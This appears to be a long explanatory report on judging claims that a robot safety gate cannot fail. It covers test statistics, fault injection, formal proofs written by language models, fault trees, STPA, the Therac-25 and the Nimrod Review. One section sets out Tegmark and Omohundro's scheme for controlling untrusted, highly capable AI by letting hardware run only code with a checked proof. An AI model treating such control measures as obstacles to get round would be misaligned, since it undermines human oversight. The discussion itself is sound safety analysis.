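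SafeGate, which applies fixed rules to a language model's list of hazards, approved none of the 100 unsafe commands in Obi and colleagues' benchmark. The upper limit on its miss rate, meaning the highest rate that fits this result reasonably well, is therefore 2.95%. The most likely rate is lower, but a gate that misses 1% of unsafe commands would still pass the same test more than a third of the time (0.99^100 = 0.37).

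The table applies the rule to a robot that proposes ten unsafe actions a day.

| Unsafe commands tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Unsafe actions approved at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 a day |
| 100 | 3% | One every 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | One every 33 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 100 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 2.7 years |

To show a miss rate below 0.1%, a test needs 3,000 commands if it allows no misses and about 4,700 if it allows one. If engineers repair the gate after a miss or switch to a new version of its language model, they have to start counting again, because the earlier results came from a different gate.

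### Which commands the limit covers

The calculation assumes that the test commands are a random sample of the unsafe commands the gate will receive in service. Obi and colleagues used a synthetic benchmark, and they based SafeGate's templates on a standard for robots in homes. Suppose 5% of the unsafe commands in a warehouse involve chemicals, the test included none of these, and the gate misses them all. The gate's miss rate in the warehouse is then at least 5%, and adding more test commands of the old kind would not reveal it.

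Repetition also weakens a test. If engineers write 100 commands by wording ten situations in ten ways each, and the gate treats every wording of a situation alike, the test gives them no more information than ten commands would. If the gate makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is then 26% instead of 3%. Obi and colleagues' simulation had ten scenarios for each of three kinds of hazard, so SafeGate's perfect score leaves an upper limit of 26% for each kind.

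The warehouse could draw its sample from the robot's own work. At ten unsafe actions a day, collecting 3,000 would take 300 days. People would have to review three million actions to find them, which at ten seconds each is more than 8,000 hours of work. Staff could write unsafe commands much faster, but they would leave out hazards they hadn't thought of, which the gate's designers probably missed too.

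### Millions of hours without a failure

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the gate's rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

| Dangerous failures per billion hours | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running nonstop | A thousand robots |
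|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (upper end of performance level d) | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 443 (the alternative limit in ISO 10218-1) | 6.8 million | 773 years | 282 days |
| 100 (upper end of level e) | 30 million | 3,425 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 (a common target for catastrophic failures in airliners) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Running a thousand robots for 125 days adds up to 342 years of operation, but it can miss faults that appear only after a single robot has run for more than 125 days. Suppose the gate's program counts hundredths of a second in a 32-bit signed number, which overflows after 248 days without a restart. No robot would reach that point during the test, so the test could not show what the gate does when the counter overflows.

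The hours also count only if someone would have noticed a failure. A gate stuck at "permitted" can approve an unsafe action without anyone noticing, because the robot may happen to hurt nobody. A fleet can therefore run for three million hours without an accident even though a gate has failed dangerously. To detect such failures, the maker has to submit unsafe commands to every gate at intervals and at the end of the test.

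Makers can show that hardware meets these targets without waiting centuries because they calculate failure rates from data on components. They can collect this data by running thousands of relays at once until some wear out, but this does not work for programs, which do not wear out.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), looked for ways to avoid such long tests and found none. They considered reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and project the trend forward, but showed that these still require too much testing when the target failure rate is very low. They also considered combining separately written programs, but nobody could establish that the programs would fail independently.

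Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what an assessor may believe. Suppose the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After three million failure-free hours, the thousand robots that passed the 125-day test would therefore have only a 50% chance of running another 125 days without a dangerous failure. To raise that chance to 99%, the fleet would first need to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure.

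An assessor who starts with strong reasons to trust the gate can accept a shorter test. But if the test is short compared with the target, most of the confidence comes from those initial reasons, and the assessor has to justify them separately. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether good development practice or experience with similar products could provide the confidence that testing can't, and found that neither was strong enough evidence for the most critical software. They also observed that dependability requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often demonstrating that a system meets them than building it.

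According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate software at the strictest safety level, but another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

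The warehouse robot's target is about a thousand times less strict than an airliner's, so a large fleet could collect enough operating hours to support it. But most of these hours come after the robots have started work among people. The maker can reduce the risk by running the new gate alongside an older one for the first few months and letting either one stop the robot.

### Fault injection and stress tests

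Engineers can test how a robot responds to rare faults by causing them deliberately, which is called fault injection. They might unplug the laser scanner, freeze its last picture, kill the gate's program halfway through a check or replace its answer with unreadable text. In each case, the robot should stop within the time its designers allowed.

Such tests can measure the robot's diagnostic coverage. If engineers inject 300 different faults and the robot detects them all, then by the rule of three it misses at most 1% of faults of this kind. If the gate's hardware has one dangerous failure per million hours, at most ten per billion hours would go undetected. Engineers can therefore support this figure with a few weeks of work, instead of observing one robot for tens of thousands of years.

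The accuracy of this estimate depends on the list of faults. Unplugging the same cable 300 times counts as one trial, and a list that leaves out frozen pictures gives no information about them. Engineers also have to weight the faults by how often they happen in service. If frozen pictures are one fault in 300 on the list but one in ten in the warehouse, the overall percentage is misleading.

Stress tests push the gate beyond its normal load. Engineers might send it requests ten times as fast as usual, fill its memory, heat its cabinet or slow its network, and record the longest response time rather than the average. Such a test of Waymo's confirmation system, with hundreds of cars sending requests at once, could have revealed the backlog before the San Francisco blackout did. The most useful tests combine load with a fault, because error handlers often run for the first time when other parts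 of the system are already failing.

### What a proof about the gate's code covers

To prove something about a program, engineers first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the part of the gate that enforces distances, it might be:

*For every possible input, if the measured distance to a person is less than the required distance, or if any reading is missing or more than 0.1 s old, the output is "refuse".*

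A person or a language model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so the proof's author doesn't have to be careful or even honest.

Tests cannot cover as many inputs as a proof can. If the gate reads two 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion possible combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. A proof covers them all by reasoning about whole groups of inputs at once, such as every distance below the limit.

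An attempted proof can also reveal a mistake. The earlier program started with "approved = True" and moved the robot if the call to the gate failed. An attempt to prove that this program moves the robot only after an approval would fail at the line that handles errors. An attempted proof would also have exposed the Therac-25's counter error, which a single random test had at most one chance in 256 of triggering.

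The proof still rests on several assumptions.

| What the proof assumes | How it could be false on the warehouse robot | What other evidence can help |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | It leaves out the distance the robot itself covers while a person approaches | Hazard analysis and trials on the floor |
| The sensor data are true | A forklift knocks the scanner so that it points at the ceiling | A second sensor of a different type |
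| The hardware follows its instructions | A memory bit sticks at "permitted" | Self-tests and a second channel |
| The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, makes no mistakes | It removes a test that it wrongly treats as unnecessary | A proof about the compiled program |
| The rest of the robot uses the verdict correctly | The motion controller treats the text "rejected" as approval | Fault injection and a search back from each motor |

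Engineers could prove that SafeGate's fixed rules work as intended, but not that its language model lists every hazard, because nobody has defined "every hazard" precisely enough to put it in the specification.

### Bugs in three verified systems

Mistaken assumptions cause failures in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the network and file system with automated tests, and checking whether bugs in one system also existed in the others.

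| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| The verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could cause the tools to accept an incorrect program |
| The specification | 2 | It did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once |
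| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The lack of protocol bugs found in the three verified systems is good evidence for proof. The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. The bugs they did find were concentrated in the components that link verified code to everything else. These components typically have only a few hundred lines, while the three systems have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each.

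Several of these bugs have close equivalents on a robot. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate network messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. If the network delivered the approval for a robot's last action twice, the duplicate could let the motors start the next action without its own approval. The designer can prevent this by numbering the approvals. Verdi's server treated the result of a single read as a whole message. A motion controller with the same flaw might receive "permitted below 0.3 m/s", read only "permitted", and drive at full speed.

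One of IronFleet's tool bugs was a fail-open error in the verifier, which could accept an incorrect program if a signal interrupted it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend fail-safe verifiers for this reason. They also built tools that test the connections between verified and unverified code rather than the verified code itself, where more testing would have added little. These tools automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

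The study covers three research prototypes and a small number of bugs, so the proportions may differ in commercial systems. The researchers also focused on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Given their main result, a robot designer with a limited test budget should still spend most of it on the places where the verified gate connects to the sensors, the network and the motors.

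### Proofs written by language models

Until recently, proof was too expensive for most robot makers. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

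Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) describes a project that started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned the expected result of each test into a statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote proofs of these statements for 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them. The proofs run to 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

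The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while these proofs show only that programs do not crash. But a robot maker could now afford a proof about a gate even if it cost ten times as much as one of these.

The new proofs close the compiler gap because they cover the machine instructions that the chip runs. They also cover more of the connecting code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about an entire Linux process, including the standard library built into the program, on the x86 processors that most PCs use. A proof like this could expose a mistake such as Verdi's partial read if its model of Linux allows a message to arrive in pieces.

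Anthropic's proofs use a model of a RISC-V chip and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution, so they don't cover a faulty chip or a gate whose programs run in parallel. The property also doesn't require the gate's answers to be right, so a gate that approved every action would satisfy it as long as the program never crashed.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Fonseca's results support their argument. They cite an Anthropic engineer who had a language model translate a software kit into formal logic and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't, in their view, establish whether the code is correct.

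Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A buyer of the warehouse robot should therefore ask for the exact statement that the maker proved and the assumptions behind it. People who know the warehouse should read that statement, especially if a language model wrote both the specification and the proof. If the specification mistakenly set the speed limit at 15 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, the proof checker would still accept a valid proof that the gate refuses every speed above 15 m/s.

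### Hardware that runs only proven code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to require proof before any program can run. Their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, is about AI systems so capable that people might not be able to trust or outwit them. In the blog post *Provably Safe Systems*, JM goes through their argument in a dialogue with Google's Gemini, which summarizes the paper.

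In their scheme, the AI writes a program together with a proof that the program obeys rules set by people. A small checker, which the AI is not allowed to write, verifies the proof, and the hardware runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one, so people can use a checker they fully understand to control a system far more capable than they are. A program that breaks the rules has no valid proof, so the AI's intentions don't matter.

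This is a fail-closed gate for programs because it refuses any program that lacks a proof. On the warehouse robot, the motor drives could accept a new door-opening skill only if it came with a proof that it never moves the arm faster than 250 mm/s near a person. An untrusted language model could then write the skill.

JM objects that predicting what an action will do requires exact physical laws and exact measurements. The reply in the dialogue is that a proof needs only a contract that keeps particular hardware within safe limits, not a simulation of the whole world. JM largely accepts this, because a prediction only has to be accurate enough to keep the system well within those limits. For example, the robot's brakes normally slow it at 3 m/s². If the proof assumes only 2.4 m/s², the calculated stopping distance from 1.5 m/s rises from 38 to 47 cm, and the proof still holds when the brakes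 are 20% weaker than usual. It no longer applies if oil on the floor reduces the deceleration below 2.4 m/s².

JM considers defining safety a much more serious problem. The rules would have to be clear to everybody and let people make their own mistakes, but not horrible ones. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as cybersecurity and nuclear launch procedures, and having expert bodies similar to the US Food and Drug Administration approve the rules. JM doubts that such experts could convince enough of the public, and concludes that the proposal is probably the best hope but likely impossible in practice.

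Tegmark and Omohundro also disagree with JM about whether people need to understand the AI's internal workings. They want researchers to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as readable code that a checker can analyse. JM sees no need for this if the AI has to supply the proof itself.

For a robot, the objection about definitions matters much more for some rules than for others. An engineer can define a speed limit or a minimum distance exactly, so proof-checking hardware could enforce it. But nobody has exactly defined "do not leave anything where it could hurt someone later", the rule broken by leaving the solvent beside the heater. Even if the checker and the chip are perfect, a relay between the chip and the motor can still weld shut.

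### A simple channel that may be perfect

Tests can support a claim that a complicated safety check has a moderate miss rate, and a proof can support high confidence in a simple check. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine the two kinds of evidence.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two channels that can each stop it from driving into an occupied aisle. The complex channel uses cameras and a neural network, and tests suggest that it misses one unsafe drive in 1,000. The simple channel compares a laser scanner's reading with a fixed distance. Its program is short enough that engineers have proved it correct. They believe it will probably never fail, and they estimate a 1 in 100 chance that it has any flaw.

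The robot makes an unsafe drive only if both channels miss it, and the simple channel can miss it only if it has a flaw. Therefore:

P(both miss) ≤ P(complex channel misses) × P(simple channel has a flaw) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 unsafe drives. To show this with tests alone, engineers would need 300,000 unsafe drives without a failure, compared with 3,000 for the complex channel.

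Knight and Leveson found that inputs that are hard for one program are often hard for another, so it is a mistake to multiply the miss rates of two ordinary programs. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the complex channel's miss rate by the probability that the simple channel has a flaw. A difficult scene, such as a dark aisle, makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it does not change whether the simple channel has a flaw.

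This argument takes both probabilities as known. In practice the engineers are unsure of them, and one mistake could make both too optimistic. For example, the same wrong stopping distance in both specifications would make the complex channel miss more often and give the simple channel a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability C that a shared error makes both channels fail every time. The bound becomes

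C + (1 − C) × 0.001 × 0.01.

If C is 1 in 10,000, the bound rises elevenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.00011. As with redundant hardware, shared causes then account for most of the bound, so having different people write the two specifications helps more than further work on either channel.

The bound is also an average over two different situations. If all ten of the robot's daily unsafe actions were drives of this kind, the system would fail at most about once in 27 years on average. But there is a 99% chance that the simple channel has no flaw and the system never fails in this way. If the channel does have a flaw, which has a 1% chance, the system could fail as often as once every 100 days, and every robot in the fleet would have the same flaw.

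The figure of 1 in 100 is a judgement, and no test can measure it directly. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified systems they examined, so a proof alone does not justify the figure either. A proof would support it much better for a comparison with a fixed distance than for a system of 20,000 lines, but the engineers also have to account for flaws in the check's specification and in its connections to the scanner and the brakes.

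The result applies only to unsafe actions that reach both channels and that the simple channel is designed to refuse. A distance check has no rule about solvents, so the chance that the check has a relevant flaw is 100% for the solvent beside the heater. In that case, the bound is no better than the complex channel's miss rate. Littlewood and Rushby also analysed channels that intervene when they should not, as MCAS did.

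## How to judge a claim that a check cannot fail or be bypassed

Littlewood and Rushby's bound holds only under certain conditions. People who build safety gates often omit such conditions and describe their gates with words like "no", "never" and "cannot", so an assessor first has to work out what those words cover.

### Three claims from 2026

Obi and colleagues write that SafeGate rejects a task if repeated repairs do not produce a plan that satisfies the contract, "ensuring that no unsafe plan reaches execution". They define a command as safe if carrying it out leads to no hazardous situation that someone could identify in advance. They also concede that no library written by people can anticipate every hazard in a home. The claim therefore holds only for plans that break a condition in the contract, and a plan that is dangerous for a reason the contract omits could still reach execution.

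BRIK64's *AI Guardrails for Robots* (2026) describes "policy circuits", small programs that allow or block each action. According to the company, no software on the AI's processor can override a block once the circuit runs on a dedicated chip. The chips are still in development, so for now customers can use the circuits only as software. The claim also covers only overriding a block. Each chip will load its circuit as a configuration, so whoever can change the configuration decides what the chip blocks. The chip will test whether its policies are complete and consistent when it powers up, but a torque limit of 200 Nm mistakenly entered instead of 80 Nm could pass that test.

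In January 2026, a developer proposed a third design on an internet forum. The design compares each action with written rules, refuses anything missing or unclear, and always gives the same verdict on the same input. That makes its decisions much easier to audit. But people still have to write the rules, and if a rule is wrong, the check will give the same wrong verdict every time.

### Five parts of one claim

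"No unsafe action can reach the motors" is true only if five separate statements are true.

| Statement | How it could be false on the warehouse robot | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules capture the hazards | No rule stops the arm from lowering a crate onto someone's hands | Hazard analysis with the people who do the work, and records of accidents and near misses |
| The decision follows the rules | A programming error skips a rule in some situations | A proof for a small program, or a large test for a learned model |
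| The inputs are true | A faulty wheel sensor reports half the real speed | Comparison with independent measurements |
| Every action passes through the gate | A handheld controller drives the wheels directly | A search back from each motor, repeated after updates |
| Faults lead to a safe state | The gate's program hangs while its output is at "permitted" | Failure analysis, and deliberate faults on the real robot |

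Strong evidence for one statement cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose that 76 of 1,000 unsafe actions get through: 50 because no rule covers the hazard, 20 because they bypass the gate, 5 because of a false sensor reading and 1 because of a programming error. Proving the program correct would only reduce the total to 75.

All three designs are strongest on the second statement, because fixed rules always give the same verdict for the same input. BRIK64's dedicated wiring would also help with the fourth, but only for commands that pass through the chip. The forum proposal addresses part of the fifth by refusing incomplete requests.

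The fifth statement is open to question in SafeGate's case. When SafeGate compiles a contract, it checks the terms in each condition against a fixed vocabulary and warns if one is invalid. The SafeGate paper does not explain whether the task can still go ahead after the warning. If it can, the robot might start work under a condition that its monitor cannot evaluate.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

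Engineers have several methods for finding the ways a gate could fail. A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, explains that it describes how the system responds to each failure of each component, one at a time. Here is one entry for the warehouse robot:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Encoder on the left wheel, from which the gate takes the robot's speed |
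| Failure mode | It misses every second pulse |
| Effect on the gate | It receives a speed of 0.75 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s |
| Effect on the robot | The gate allows 9 cm for braking, but the robot needs 38 cm |
| Detection | On a straight drive, the encoders on both wheels should agree |
| Remedy | Stop if they disagree by more than 10% |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits hardware because engineers can list every part and its known failure modes. Because they analyze each failure separately, they can miss accidents that happen only when two failures combine.

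### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Under an OR, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND, all of them have to occur. The tree below uses invented probabilities for each time the gate refuses an action:

```
Motors keep their power after the gate refuses    0.000011
  OR
  |-- Gate output stuck at "permitted"            0.000010
  |-- Both relays stay closed                     0.000001
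        AND
        |-- Relay 1 stays closed                  0.001
        |-- Relay 2 stays closed                  0.001
```

The stuck output leads to the top of the tree without passing through an AND gate, so it is a single point of failure. It also accounts for about 90% of the total, so adding a third relay would hardly help.

The tree contains only the causes that the analyst thought of. If the analyst missed a short circuit that can weld both relays at once, with a probability of 1 in 20,000, adding it raises the total from 0.000011 to 0.000061. The first result was too low by a factor of more than five, although every number in the tree was correct.

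### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, can find accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts first list the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which parts of the system control which others. Then they take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "the gate approves an arm movement", the result might be:

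| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The gate does not approve a movement that people need | It refuses to let the arm lift a crate off a trapped hand |
| The gate approves a movement that is dangerous | It lets the arm lower a crate while a packer's hands are on the table |
| The approval comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It lets the gripper open before the crate rests on the table |
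| The approval ends too soon or lasts too long | It stays valid after a packer steps up to the table |

Finally, the analysts work out how each case could happen. The robot's laser scanner scans at ankle height. If a packer leans over the table from the far side, their feet may be outside the area it scans. The scanner correctly reports that the area is clear, the gate correctly applies its rule, and the crate comes down on the packer's hands. An FMEA would miss this because every part is working. The remedy is to require the robot to detect hands above the table as well.

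STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show that a relay is reliable enough. Its results also depend on what the analysts know, so a group that includes a packer is more likely to think of the hands.

### Faults that a designer may leave out

ISO 13849 allows designers to leave certain faults out of the analysis as if they could not happen, which is called fault exclusion. If a maker claims that no single fault can defeat its gate, an assessor should ask for a list of the excluded faults, because the claim does not cover them.

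The draft of the next ISO 13849-2 requires designers to justify and document every fault exclusion. An exclusion is valid only while the part operates within its specified ratings.

| Fault | Can a designer exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Two wires short together | Yes, for example if they run in separate cables or a duct protects them from damage |
| A wire breaks | No |
| A position switch does not open | Yes, if its contacts meet the standard for direct opening, but not at performance level e |
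| A relay contact does not open | No |
| An integrated circuit malfunctions | No |

Suppose the wire that carries the "permitted" signal runs beside a power wire along the robot's moving arm. Repeated bending could wear through the insulation, so the designer cannot exclude a short circuit. Running the wires in separate cables would justify the exclusion, and the documentation should record each cable's type and route. An exclusion can still be wrong. For example, lead-free tin plating can grow needles several hundred micrometres long, which can short contacts that look safely separated.

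The rule on integrated circuits matters most for a gate that runs on one chip. A single fault in the chip could disable both the safety function and the self-test meant to detect it. According to the draft, one chip is therefore highly unlikely to provide the fault tolerance or detection that categories 2 to 4 require, unless it meets special design rules in IEC 61508. Those rules would also matter for a dedicated safety chip like the one BRIK64 is developing.

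### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, relied mainly on software to keep the machine safe but left all programming errors out of its safety analysis. One programmer wrote that software over several years.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. Leveson and Turner report that AECL assumed extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and that it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It included only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. If the first figure is a rate per hour, the eleven machines that AECL installed would together make that error about once in a million years of nonstop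 operation.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have been responsible.

| Date | Event | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | The machine burns a patient in Marietta, Georgia | Engineers tell the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault is not possible |
| July 1985 | Overdose in Hamilton, Ontario | AECL blames a small switch, modifies it and claims a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" |
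| December 1985 | Overdose in Yakima, Washington | A letter rules out any malfunction or operator error and mentions no similar cases |
| March 1986 | Fatal overdose in Tyler, Texas | An engineer reportedly explains that the machine cannot overdose a patient |
| April 1986 | Second fatal overdose in Tyler | AECL reproduces the fault after the hospital's physicist explains how |

At Tyler, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The program then set one part for X-rays and another for electrons, and had no check for the mismatch. The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000, but the display showed that he had received too little.

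AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it overdosed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then found that the fault appeared only when the operator edited the data quickly. The engineers' tests had shown only that the fault did not occur under the conditions they tried.

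The claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude also did harm. Leveson and Turner quote a physicist at Yakima who said the figure was one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose. AECL had calculated it for changes made in response to a suspected switch failure, so it was not evidence that the software was safe.

AECL's later analysis included software but gave every software event the same rate of one per 10,000 hours. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for every kind of failure in a car. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled the beam's scanning and energy and found no faulty paths, but the code was too complicated for the inspection to give high confidence in it. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner also describe a circuit AECL added to stop the beam after one pulse of dangerously high radiation,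 whatever the cause.

A hardware backup protects against software errors only if it works independently of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that designers still use. An assessor of the warehouse robot should therefore check whether the relay that cuts motor power can still open after the gate's computer has frozen.

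### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The five statements above could form the outline of a safety case for the warehouse robot.

The method's known weakness is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod.

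Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable in the area where the fire probably started, although the air force's own inquiry found the fleet had about 40 fuel leaks a year. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them.

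Leveson has argued that a safety case encourages this kind of mistake because the people writing it set out to show that the system is safe. She recommends that analysts instead look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in STPA.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the method is sound and that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter, have them written in-house and rename them "risk cases". The computer scientist John Rushby and others have proposed that reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and that the people who wrote the safety case answer each one. If the warehouse robot's safety case states that the robot stops within 38 cm, a defeater might be that the floor is sometimes wet. The maker would then have to test the brakes on a wet floor or limit the claim to dry floors.

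This reply is convincing if the reviewers have the time, access and a reason to look for defeaters. Otherwise, a safety case can make an untested belief look well supported. STPA can also supply many of the defeaters, so a maker can use both methods.

### What an independent assessor adds

An assessor from outside the company has less reason to want to find the system safe and may not share the designers' assumptions. Leveson and Turner quote a 1987 proposal by J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute that an independent panel should analyse each new type of radiotherapy accelerator before hospitals in a region could use it. Many hospitals already tested a new machine's interlocks, but few had the time or money to examine its whole design.

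The assessor also needs the maker's records of failures at other sites. Each hospital with a Therac-25 knew about its own injured patients, while the maker, AECL, had received reports from several hospitals. The US Air Force required contractors on its space systems to report past failures and accidents, including those of other systems with similar hardware. Leveson and Turner consider the full Air Force programme impractical for commercial products, but suggest that governments could require manufacturers to give users similar information.

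Independence does not guarantee a thorough assessment. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work without checking it properly. A buyer of the warehouse robot should ask what the assessor examined, which tests it ran itself and whether it could publish an unfavourable result. A certificate for the gate's relay board, for example, is not evidence that the gate's rules cover the hazards in a warehouse.

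### EU rules on safety functions that use machine learning

The EU Machinery Regulation will require third-party assessment of some learned safety functions from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need this assessment. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers machines with such systems built in, though only those systems need the assessment.

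It is not yet clear which models count as self-evolving. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the product certification company Intertek, argues that the term may include models that finished training before sale, if they adapt during operation. The warehouse robot's planner probably does not trigger the rule, because it proposes actions and performs no safety function, but a gate that uses a language model might. A maker that sells a gate with fixed distance rules as a separate safety component can assess the gate itself if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Makers therefore have a reason to use fixed rules in the gate wherever these are good enough.

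Compliance with the European Union's machinery regulation does not prove that a gate cannot fail, because the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a maker to meet every objective. The design must then come as close as possible. Some of the requirements still sound absolute. A fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. These devices must also "not be easy to by-pass", which is weaker than requiring that a bypass be impossible. Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and their software-based safety systems must record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year.

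The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, the EU changed the rules so that the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a UK government memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly, they cover areas such as data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. Until machinery standards for AI are available, makers can use the standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

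Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves safeguards for workers uncertain for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to detect a person and leaves no record to help the driver find out why. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the legislators said they aimed to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

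The delay is not specific to machinery, since the amended AI Act also applies its high-risk requirements to other regulated products only from August 2028. The objection about records is stronger. From January 2027, a self-evolving braking system will have to keep data on its decisions, but only so that the maker can show compliance when a national authority asks. The regulation gives the driver no right to that data.

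### Rewriting an absolute claim

Suppose the warehouse robot's brochure promises that "no unsafe action can reach the motors". With invented test results, a version that a buyer could check might read:

| Element | Bounded claim |
|---|---|
| Scope | The gate prevents the wheeled base from driving into a standing or walking adult at speeds up to 1.5 m/s. The claim does not cover the arm or the contents of crates. |
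| Assumptions | The floor is dry and level, the load is within the stated limit, the scanner is in its original position, and the gate runs software version 4.2. |
| Failure rate | The hardware has fewer than 443 dangerous failures per billion hours. The gate approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe drives, with 95% confidence. |
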